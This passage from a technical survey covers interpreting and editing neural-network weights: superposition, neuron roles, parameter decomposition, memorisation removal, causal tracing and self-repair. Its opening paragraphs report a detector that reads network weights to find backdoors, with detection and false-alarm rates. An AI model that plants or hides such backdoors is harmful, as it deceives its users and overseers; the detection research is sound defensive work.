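The reader handled unfamiliar attacks better. In a separate test with only the first type, it scored 0.93 and detected 94% of the backdoors, but it also flagged 20% of the clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the flagged networks would actually have one.

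Kabra and colleagues point out that the reader detects statistical signs of a backdoor, not its mechanism. An editor would need to know which weights to change. Their way of feeding in weights also becomes impractical beyond a few million weights, and even small language models have far more.

### What no reader could find there

Better readers could overcome many of these failures, because the weights, together with the network's design, determine its output for every possible input. They do not determine which inputs people will give it. The damage from an edit, averaged over its use, is

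$$\sum_x p(x)\; d\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_{\theta^*}(x)\big)$$

where $p(x)$ is how often input $x$ occurs and $d$ is the distance between the outputs before and after the edit. A perfect reader could calculate $d$ for any input, but would still have to get $p$ from somewhere else.

A single matrix is enough to show this. If an edit adds $r a^\top$ to it, the average squared change in its output is

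$$\|r\|^2\; a^\top C\, a, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$$

where $C$ is the summary of the data that ROME estimates from Wikipedia. Let $r$ have length 1 and $a$ be $(1, 0)$. If all the inputs are $(0, 1)$, the edit changes nothing. If they are all $(1, 0)$, the average change is 1. The weights are the same in both cases, so no examination of them could tell the editor which case applies.

Whether an edit damages a network can depend on the inputs. Removing background information from CLIP helped because the test pictures had misleading backgrounds. In ordinary photographs, waterbirds usually appear near water, so the same edit would remove a useful clue.

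Training leaves traces of its data in the weights. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular vectors of transformer matrices with the main directions of the models' activations. The two overlap considerably wherever the singular values depart from those of a random matrix. An editor could use such traces as a rough substitute for $C$, but they reflect the training data, which may differ from the inputs the model receives in use. For example, a model trained on the whole web may be used mainly to answer questions about insurance claims.

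An editor can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting where an edit acts, as with the gated modules in *Don't Train It, Write It*. One can prove from the weights that such a module has no effect on text without its trigger. But how often the trigger appears in text unrelated to the task depends on what users write, which can't be read from the weights.

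## Neurons and weight components as units with a role

The side effects of editing part of a network's weights depend on what else that part does. An editor can rewrite the outgoing weights of a neuron that fires only on emoticons without disturbing much else, but if the neuron also fires on legal citations, the same edit changes how the network handles those too. It would help to know which parts of a network have only one role. Researchers have looked for such parts among individual neurons and, more recently, among components made by splitting the weights mathematically.

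### Knowledge neurons and superposition

Neurons (MLP units) are the obvious candidates for units with a role, because each has its own key and value. The Knowledge Neurons method of Dai and colleagues identified a few neurons for each fact, but editing GPT-2 XL with it hardly worked. Explaining neurons one at a time also had little success. In 2023, Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Many of the others seemed polysemantic.

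The leading explanation was superposition, which *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as representing more features than there are neurons, in nearly perpendicular directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French. Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share them if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

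$$a = (1, 0), \qquad b = (-0.5, 0.87), \qquad c = (-0.5, -0.87)$$

When only $a$ is present, its overlaps with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero leaves only $a$. When $a$ and $b$ are both present, each is recovered at only half its strength. The arrangement therefore works well if the features rarely occur together, as is true of most topics in text.

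The first neuron takes part in all three features, so any edit to its outgoing weights affects all of them. A network could also combine almost any features that seldom occur together, so knowing one of a neuron's roles would be little help in predicting what else an edit might change.

But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Two neurons could represent two features along $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. There are only as many features as neurons, and the directions are perpendicular, yet both neurons respond to both features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that polysemantic neurons also arise in networks with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, partly because tools such as sparse autoencoders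 can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

### The case that networks are already clean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata argues that he and much of the field misread the original evidence for superposition. He describes the essay as an informal working hypothesis. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks.

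The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. It responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. When Cammarata looked again for a common feature in the images that activate it most strongly, he saw a V shape. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata found more than a hundred neurons of this kind in the network, each of which detects a pose that different objects can have.

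He blames the remaining difficulty in interpreting InceptionV1 mostly on its design, which made the later layers overflow, and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. A version with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, raised that share to 99% to 100%. The comparison is useful because a simple shortage of neurons should have caused the same trouble in both versions.

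The evidence for language models is more preliminary. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports the essay's estimate that in Qwen3-32B, a large open model, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron in a gated MLP can either add its value to the residual stream or subtract it, and a pole is apparently one of these two directions.

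Many of the neurons with one main job also respond to other patterns, which Cammarata attributes to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first learns one pattern and then extends to related ones. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

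If this is right, editing single neurons becomes more predictable but no more precise. Deleting the "iy" neuron would still affect "do it yourself", but an editor could guess that from the neuron's main job and test for it. Under superposition, the side effects could appear anywhere. Cammarata also suggests thinking of a neuron as a gate. He says the better question is what it "lets through and what it keeps out" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*). This view is useful for editing because an editor has to know what a neuron does to later layers as well as what makes it fire.

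### How much a main job tells an editor

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said it does not significantly change the big picture. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Whether a neuron has one meaning or several depends on how meanings are defined. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if it is species. People are also good at finding patterns after the fact. The students who examined 160 keys for Geva and colleagues found at least one pattern in every key. The evidence for the V shape is stronger if the pool table and the bullet train were predicted from it than if they were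 among the images that suggested it.

Cammarata's general answer is that a neuron with two or three meanings should count as one neuron with grouped meanings, because the network treats them similarly. He has made a partial concession about the cat-and-car neuron. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision states that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Deleting it to stop the classifier recognising cats would therefore also harm its recognition of cars.

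The loose definition also affects comparisons over time. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. The sampling error is only about two percentage points, but the result is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, which came from weaker tools and a different test. The blogger thezvi, who thinks well of the essay, gives a similar warning in *I Can See Everything* about the rise from 1.7% to 90%. The 90% is also for a different model.

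Nanda's other worry, as Hindustan Times reports it, matters more for editing. Even if someone understands part of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. The neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something quite different when it fires together with another neuron.

A description of a neuron's main job can leave out its weak activity. Suppose a neuron's activity is 10 on the one token in 10,000 where it does its main job, and 0.1 on all the others. Over 10,000 tokens, the squared activity adds up to 100 for the main job and about 100 for everything else. An audit of the neuron's strongest examples would identify the job correctly but miss half of what the neuron adds to the residual stream by this measure. The essay allows that low-level activity may have some use. This activity may be harmless noise to a reader trying to understand the neuron,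 but deleting the neuron removes it too.

Other critics were harsher. In *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings are understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, since someone could identify the main job of most neurons without knowing how they produce an answer together. A planned technical companion paper on models with trillions of weights had not appeared when these reports came out.

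Part of the claim has independent support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. On this basis, they used gradients to trace computations through individual neurons.

### Changing one neuron at a time

None of this measures the side effects of a weight edit. The *Neuron Persona Library* comes closest to a systematic test of single neurons. It raised and then lowered the activity of each of a language model's 442,368 MLP neurons, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

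So a single neuron can change an answer completely, even while hundreds of others are active. But it is unlikely that 34,000 neuron poles all function to choose an identity. A strong push probably takes the residual stream well outside its normal range, and the model then produces whatever lies in that direction. An edit that enlarges a neuron's value could have the same problem. The library also uses only one question, so it does not measure specificity.

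A neuron with one job may also share that job with other neurons. Cammarata found that bigger models learn narrower neurons, so a broad concept such as deception would be spread over many of them, each covering a small part. Editing any one would change little, and changing the concept would require finding them all.

### Splitting the weights into components

Attention matrices pose a different problem because one computation can be spread over several heads, and one head can take part in several computations. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's CTO, expects researchers to need different tools for different parts of a network. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, and proposes parameter decomposition for attention.

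Parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum of components and looks for a sum in which the network needs only a few components for any one input. The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), gave each component a value for every weight in the model. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes it, the method estimated how much each component mattered for an input, added up the $k$ most important ones, and ran the network with only these. Training pushed the output of this run towards the original network's output, the sum of all components towards the original weights, and each component towards low rank.

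A hundred components take a hundred times the memory of the model. The stochastic method therefore splits each matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. In small networks with known mechanisms, these methods recovered the mechanisms, including ones that did not line up with neurons or heads and ones that worked on features in superposition. In a small transformer trained to copy earlier text, they also found the attention heads that do the copying. Researchers had applied the stochastic method to only one layer of a real language model, GPT-2 small.

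Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model, apart from its input and output word matrices. They call their version adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes every matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

where $V_c$ determines which inputs a subcomponent responds to, $U_c$ is what it writes, and $\Delta$ is a remainder that training keeps small. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which a singular value decomposition doesn't allow. Training repeats these steps:

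1. Run the original model on a batch of text and store its internal vectors and its output.
2. Give the internal vectors to a second network, which predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. One set of these numbers is random, and gradient ascent chooses another set to do as much damage as possible.
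4. Run the model with the reduced weights and measure how far its output moves from the original.
5. Use gradient descent to adjust the subcomponents and the second network.

A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays whole, while one with importance 0 may be weakened by any amount. The loss has five terms:

$$L = \beta_1 L_{\text{adv}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{rand}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{imp}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{freq}} + \beta_5 L_{\Delta}$$

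One reconstruction term measures how much the output changes under the worst reductions, and the other measures the change under random reductions. $L_\Delta$ is the size of the remainder. $L_{\text{imp}}$ is the average over tokens of $\sum_c g_c^{\,p}$, with $p > 0$, so it favours explanations with few subcomponents.

The worst-case test is needed because a test that removes all the unimportant pieces together is too easy to pass. Suppose one piece raises the score of a word by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would pass as unimportant under this lenient test, even though removing either one alone shifts the score. Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which each training text has its own component, fitted to reproduce the output on that text, and one last component holds everything left over. This decomposition would pass the lenient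 test perfectly, but it would only be a lookup table. It fails the worst-case test, where the other components may be present in any combination.

The frequency term stops unrelated jobs from sharing a piece. Being of rank one is not enough to prevent this, because the sum of two rank-one pieces can itself have rank one. For a subcomponent that is fully important on $n$ tokens of a batch, the penalty is proportional to

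$$n \log_2(1+n)$$

If one piece does two separate jobs on 50 tokens each, then $n$ is 100 and the penalty is 666. Splitting it into two pieces, one for each job, lowers the total to 567. If both halves were needed on all 100 tokens, splitting would double the penalty, so the penalty discourages splitting a piece that does a single job.

### What the decomposition found

The model was small, with 67 million weights in four layers, and was trained on a large collection of English text and code. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 subcomponents for its 24 matrices. After they trained the decomposition, 9,972 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 of these, or about 2%, were needed for each token.

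Many subcomponents had recognisable roles. One subcomponent of a query matrix was important on certain forms of "to be", and together with a subcomponent of a key matrix it detected phrases such as "it is". In attention layers, a typical subcomponent spanned several heads, which supports the suspicion that a head is often the wrong unit to edit.

How well the pieces account for the model depends on how many are kept. In the table, the error is the average next-token prediction loss, and the last column gives the point in the original training at which the model had the same error.

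| Subcomponents in place | Error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

So 205 pieces per token reproduce roughly what the model could do after an eighth of its training. That is good for a method that simplifies a whole model at once, but these pieces leave out much of what the model learned later.

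Weakening certain sets of supposedly unimportant pieces together can also ruin the model's output. The distance between the original and the reduced model's output probabilities (the KL divergence) was 0.83 when gradient ascent had 20 steps to find a harmful combination, 3.8 with 80 steps, and 40 with 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that total robustness isn't the right goal, since a thorough search can always exploit tiny effects, but they say they don't know how much robustness is enough. An editor is unlikely to hit on one of the worst combinations by accident, though the risk presumably grows with the number of pieces in the edit.

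They also deleted subcomponents to test explanations of particular behaviours. After the text "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. In a short explanation with 14 subcomponents, two in the MLPs were supposed to supply this bracket. Removing one of them from the full model lowered the probability to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing marks, such as a round bracket, so the two subcomponents seem to determine which kind of bracket the model writes, not whether it writes one.

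The edit had the predicted effect, but the explanation behind the prediction was far from complete. The 14 subcomponents predicted the bracket only when every other subcomponent was reduced as the second network specified, and they failed the worst-case test. For a similar prediction, after "< u", an explanation that took the worst case into account needed 162 subcomponents.

### Rewriting one component by hand

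Bushnaq and colleagues then tried to change a behaviour: whatever emoticon the model was about to write, it should write the surprised face, ":o". A colon can begin an emoticon but usually doesn't, so changing the colon's row in the word matrix would have affected far too much. In the second matrix of one MLP, however, they found six subcomponents that responded to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one of the six and replaced what it writes:

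$$W' = W - \Big(U_c + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\Big) V_c^\top$$

Here $u_o$ is the row for "o" in the output word matrix, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The sign is negative because $V_c \cdot x$ happens to be negative where this subcomponent fires. If $V_c \cdot x$ is −2 and $\alpha$ is 3, the new piece adds a vector of length 6 in the direction of $u_o$.

This is a rank-one update like ROME's, except that its row vector is a direction the decomposition had already linked to a role. Once the directions had been mapped to roles, the edit required no examples or gradients.

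As intended, the edit made the model much more likely to write "o" after the start of an emoticon. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix, with a penalty for changing other predictions. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and on text in general.

| LoRA training examples | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on other text |
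|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA did better | manual edit did better |
| 947 | LoRA did better | LoRA did better |

On general text, editing based on an understanding of the weights therefore worked better than using ten examples but worse than using a thousand. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the task because the model seemed to have subcomponents for emoticons alone, and that this was the first editing method they tried. A later layer still processes the new vector before it reaches the output, so choosing a better direction might reduce the side effects.

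The comparison also depends on the decomposition, because the same subcomponent determined where the edited model should write "o", which examples LoRA was trained on, and which text counted as unaffected. If the other five emoticon subcomponents cover cases that this one misses, the test would not count those cases as failures.

Editing a subcomponent is also risky because its role can depend on the sign of $V_c \cdot x$. In some decompositions, subcomponents had one role when $V_c \cdot x$ was strongly positive and an unrelated role when it was strongly negative, much like the two poles of Cammarata's neurons. Rewriting $U_c$ in such a subcomponent changes both roles, in opposite directions.

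### Separating memorised text by curvature

*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* (Merullo et al., Goodfire, November 2025) sorts the components of a weight matrix by how many inputs depend on them, a coarser approach that doesn't name a role for each component. The method uses the same curvature matrix as CrispEdit.

Suppose 10,000 training passages all depend on one direction in the weights, with a curvature of 1 each, while another direction matters only for a single memorised passage, with a curvature of 100. Averaged over all the passages, the shared direction has a curvature of 1 and the other has a curvature of 0.01. The directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore include those that store individual passages. CrispEdit removes the high-curvature part of each gradient, whereas Merullo and colleagues remove the low-curvature part of each weight matrix.

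The edited models recited far fewer memorised passages, including passages that nobody had picked out for removal. They held up well on logical reasoning and on questions whose answers were in the accompanying text, but got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from memory. The edit therefore separates broad skills from narrow ones, but it can't remove memorised text without also harming narrow skills such as arithmetic.

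CrispEdit puts new facts into low-curvature directions. If those directions also hold the model's existing facts, new facts will tend to disturb old ones. That would fit CrispEdit's results on CounterFact, where the model kept its general abilities but its answers about neighbouring subjects changed.

### Training networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network to be less tangled from the start, rather than untangle it afterwards. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching quotation mark, they could reduce the model to a small circuit whose connections a person can follow. The circuit could do the task on its own, and removing it made the rest of the network fail at the task.

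Such a circuit makes it easier to predict an edit's effects, because an editor can list everything that reads from a given neuron. But the researchers tested their circuits by deleting parts, which shows that the parts matter for the task but gives little evidence of how specific the effect of rewriting a weight would be. The zeros also make a sparse model worse at predicting text than an ordinary model of similar size, and the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. An editor who has to change an existing model can't use this approach directly.

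### The data behind the maps

All of these maps require data, and most require gradients, even where the later edit needs neither. VPD trains its subcomponents by gradient descent on text and uses more gradients to search for harmful combinations. The curvature method needs gradients from a sample of text. A sparse transformer is trained in the ordinary way, with an extra constraint. Reading neurons as Cammarata does is the least demanding in this respect, since it takes forward passes on many inputs and a person or AI system to interpret the results.

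The compute needed for a decomposition is easier to justify if many edits can reuse it, as thousands of ROME edits can reuse one table of Wikipedia statistics. So far, VPD has been used for only one edit on one small model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only for the text that matters to a particular edit, which should take less compute.

A map is also limited by the text used to make it, because the program measures each subcomponent's importance only on that text. If a model had learned both English and Finnish, a decomposition based only on English text could give the subcomponents for Finnish an importance near zero, and an editor who trusted the map might overwrite them.

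## What an account of roles must state before an edit can be trusted

*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Peter Hase and three colleagues, tested whether tracing a fact helps an editor choose the layer in which to change it, and found that it hardly helps. Meng, Bau and colleagues had chosen ROME's layer using causal tracing, which finds the internal vectors that carry a fact. Their choice reflected the obvious use for a map of a network, which is to edit the weights that the map links to a behaviour.

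### Where a fact is and where to change it

Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one by restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn, and measured how close each edit brought the false answer's probability to 100%.

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at a given layer were generally not easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variation in success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

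ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the conclusion was the same for rewordings and neighbouring facts, for GPT-2 XL, for MEMIT and fine-tuning, and for erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing did best on an artificial task in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. That is nearly what tracing itself measures, and even there tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

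Both findings can be true because tracing identifies the vectors that carry the fact now, whereas editing requires knowing where a new vector would change the answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream. If layer 16 adds 4 to the score of "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 that ends up adding 10 to the score of "Paris" can make "Paris" the answer without any edit to layer 16. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so.

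Later work has mostly confirmed this result. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients instead of tracing to choose the layer. However, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between tracing effects and edit success across the layers of one model, LLaDA, though the relationship varied between models. Tracing may therefore sometimes find a good region for edits in general, even if tracing a particular fact gives no further help.

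### When the location does matter

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) raise the most interesting objection in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that tracing effects on the output is of little use, but they tried to find the specific stage where a model looks up a fact about a subject. For facts about athletes, they trained simple classifiers to read the athlete's sport from the internal vectors. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly. For comparison, they fine-tuned equally large parts of the network chosen by tracing or at random.

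The task was to make a model associate 16 or 64 athletes with the wrong sport. Most of the edits failed when the question became multiple choice, but edits at the lookup stage still worked, with accuracy more than 40% higher than elsewhere. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits at the lookup stage. This relearning test showed a clear difference between edit locations in only one of their tasks. When they changed all the players of one sport to golfers, most locations did about equally well.

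Their explanation is that tracing tends to pick out the parts that turn a fact into an answer in a particular format. If an edit changes only those parts, the old fact remains in the residual stream, and the model can still give it as an answer in another format.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose which weights would store a set of facts, so they did not have to find them afterward. They trained language models on the personal details of 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights in most of the network. They then used several methods to remove the details of three groups. They scored each method's precision as the probability that its changes pointed more strongly to a weight holding those details than to one that did not, so a score of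 0.5 is chance.

A method that was told which weights to change scored 0.915. The best ordinary method scored 0.515, although it suppressed the answers nearly as well. After some further training on other people's details, the informed method also led to the fewest leaked email addresses, but the two methods were equally resistant to leaking phone and driver's licence numbers. Boglioni and colleagues note that ordinary models may not store such details in any particular place, so the experiment shows the value of knowing the location only for models that do.

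The location matters more for removing a model's old answer than for making it give a new one, because removal fails if any usable copy of the old answer remains, while a new answer only has to outweigh the old one.

### A name that survives symmetries

An account of roles must first name what has each role. "Unit 4,012 of layer 6" is a poor name because reordering the units changes the number without changing any output. Han and colleagues describe all the weight settings connected by such symmetries as one equivalence class. A sound account would describe every member of the class the same way. It could describe an MLP unit by the inputs that activate it and what it then adds to the residual stream.

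Attention heads have a less visible symmetry. A head decides how much one token attends to another by computing a score from their vectors $x$ and $y$:

$$(W_Q x)\cdot(W_K y) = x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, y$$

Only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ matters. For any invertible matrix $A$, an editor can replace the query matrix $W_Q$ with $AW_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ with $(A^{-1})^\top W_K$, and every score stays the same. Suppose both matrices start as the 2×2 identity. One equivalent pair is

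$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Setting the top right weight of the query matrix to zero changes nothing in the original head, where it was already zero. In the equivalent head, it changes the score for $x = (0, 1)$ and $y = (1, 0)$ from 0 to −1. The two heads computed the same thing before the edit, so that weight has no role of its own. The product of the query and key matrices does have a role, because it is the same in both heads. Models that mark position by rotating queries and keys, such as Llama and Qwen, allow fewer such replacements, but still some.

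The output matrix has a similar symmetry. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the token scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a row promotes its token only relative to the other rows.

This also matters in practice because it explains why the programs from Li and colleagues' experiments transferred to separately trained networks but the weight changes did not.

### When the unit acts, what it writes and what reads it

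An account of a unit's role must also state when the unit fires. Skianis and Likas's edits for opposites worked after "Input:" and "Output:" and mostly failed after "Q:" and "A:". A reader told that the edited unit was "the unit for opposites" would have expected success with both wordings. If the unit had instead been described as "a unit that fires at the end of prompts in this format and adds the vector for opposites", the reader could have predicted the failure, and also the damage to other tasks in the same format. The second description is more exact about when the unit fires but needs no deeper theory of language.

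The unit writes a vector, with a length and a sign, and the vector's effect depends on the parts of the network that read it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, isolate the part of this effect that does not pass through later components. This direct effect is the amount a component's output adds to the correct token's score when multiplied directly by the output matrix. If no later part of the model responded, removing the component would lower the score by exactly that amount.

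In practice the two numbers differ. For example, a head may have a direct effect of 0.5, yet replacing its output with its output on unrelated text lowers the score by only 0.2. Rushing and Nanda call the difference self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

Even the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length, can produce this difference. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the normalisation scales up what is left. Suppose the correct token's score is 10, of which the head contributes 0.5. If removing the head raises the rescaling factor by 2%, the new score is $1.02 \times 9.5 = 9.69$, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a typical head's direct effect. An account that ignores normalisation will therefore overstate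 an edit's effect.

### Duplicates and counterweights

The case is harder when another unit can do the same job. Suppose two units each add 3 to a total, and the network outputs "yes" if the total is more than 2.

| Units in place | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | yes |
| Either one alone | 3 | yes |
| Neither | 0 | no |

An editor who deletes one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters. Deleting both flips the decision. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the interaction between the units is

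$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither}) = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$$

It would be zero if their effects simply added up. No list of single deletions contains this number.

The editor can also flip the decision by rewriting just one unit, but only if the editor knows what the other unit writes. The rewritten unit must write −1 or less to cancel enough of the remaining 3. Astra's repair of Qwen worked roughly this way, since the 64 units it reversed cancelled most of what other units wrote along the same direction.

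Language models contain something similar. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which makes backups useful. Rushing and Nanda found the same effect when they removed single attention heads from several families of models and tested them on ordinary text. The compensation was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, and the model did better without the head.

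Some apparent self-repair comes from later components that offset earlier ones, rather than from duplicates. Suppose one component adds 3 to a token's score and a later one subtracts 70% of that, for a net effect of 0.9. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.9, and it looks as if something had repaired the other 2.1. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the self-repair to small sets of neurons that behave like this, with different neurons involved in different prompts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from this kind of subtraction, which already happens in the intact model.

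An editor has to distinguish the two cases because they call for different edits. Doubling a component that has a 70% counterweight raises its net effect from 0.9 to 1.8, but doubling one of the two duplicates changes nothing because the decision was already "yes".

True backups are difficult to find because they do little until something else fails. In GPT-2 small, earlier researchers had identified three attention heads that copy the right name into a certain kind of sentence, and eight backup heads that take over if those three are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested ways to find the eight. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.603, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing each head's importance before and after removing the main three scored 0.941, but this method requires already knowing which heads those three are.

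Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup heads also copy names in other text, so "backup" describes their role only in this task. Deleting them as redundant would impair name copying in that other text.

### Interaction with everything else

Testing every combination of units is infeasible. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. The language model in the *Neuron Persona Library* has 442,368 MLP neurons, which form nearly 98 billion pairs, even without counting groups of three. An account of roles therefore has to predict which combinations matter, for instance by listing the units that write along the same direction and are read by the same later component.

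Edits interact in the same way. Knowing when each edit acts would have been enough to predict the conflicts that Skianis and Likas saw when they combined pairs of edits.

The damage an edit does also depends on how much the network's representations overlap. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models using the same data and removal methods. With all three methods, models with less entangled representations kept more of the knowledge they were supposed to retain for the same amount of forgetting. Some side effects therefore come from the model being edited, and a better account of roles would predict them but not prevent them.

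### Networks whose roles are known in advance

Some networks have a full account of their roles because people built them from one. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues (2023), turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Each variable in the program gets its own part of the residual stream, so an editor can look up which steps write it and which read it. Dugan and colleagues (2025) construct MLPs that store chosen facts.

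A very small fact store shows what such knowledge makes possible. Place eight subjects at equal distances around a circle, so that neighbouring vectors are 45 degrees apart and overlap by 0.707. Give each subject one unit with the activation

$$\frac{\max(0,\; k_i \cdot x - 0.707)}{0.293}$$

Each unit's activation is 1 for its own subject and exactly 0 for the other seven. An editor can therefore rewrite one answer and prove that the others will stay the same, even though the eight facts share only two dimensions. But the proof covers only the eight listed inputs. An input halfway between two subjects activates both of their units at 0.74, so editing the answer for either subject also changes the output there.

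Ok and Lee ran a larger test on networks that language models wrote from scratch. When Claude Opus 5.5 could choose the design, it stored its science facts in a table, with one written sentence per row. It also compiled facts into ordinary two-layer transformers. They removed 40 random lines from each network's source text, one at a time, rebuilding the network after each removal and counting how many of its 3,530 test answers changed.

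| Network | Answers changed per line | Changed answers that share a word with the line | All questions that do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, first run | 0.9 | 75% | 16% |
| Table, second run | 0.8 | 88% | 13% |
| Transformer, first run | 4.8 | 71% | 8% |
| Transformer, second run | 1,350.7 | 7% | 7% |

In the first three networks, removing a sentence had few side effects, and most were ones a reader of that sentence would expect. In another table design, edits to two of the 40 lines changed 23 and 30 answers, while edits to the other 38 changed about 0.5 on average. Those two lines assigned words to concepts, so many facts depended on them. Knowing what reads each line would have shown beforehand that these two were risky to edit.

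The second transformer failed because its build script drew the vectors for all words from one stream of random numbers, so removing a line shifted the stream and changed nearly every weight. Every weight still had a stated meaning, but the edit had moved the other meanings.

Even perfect records do not prevent interference. On a task with written answers, Claude packed about 2,800 answer words into 58 dimensions of a transformer. Its scoring rule achieved an F1 of 0.37 on practice questions without interference, but about 0.25 inside the network. Legible networks are also much weaker. The first table answered 50.8% of the science questions correctly, while a pretrained and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B answered 82.1%.

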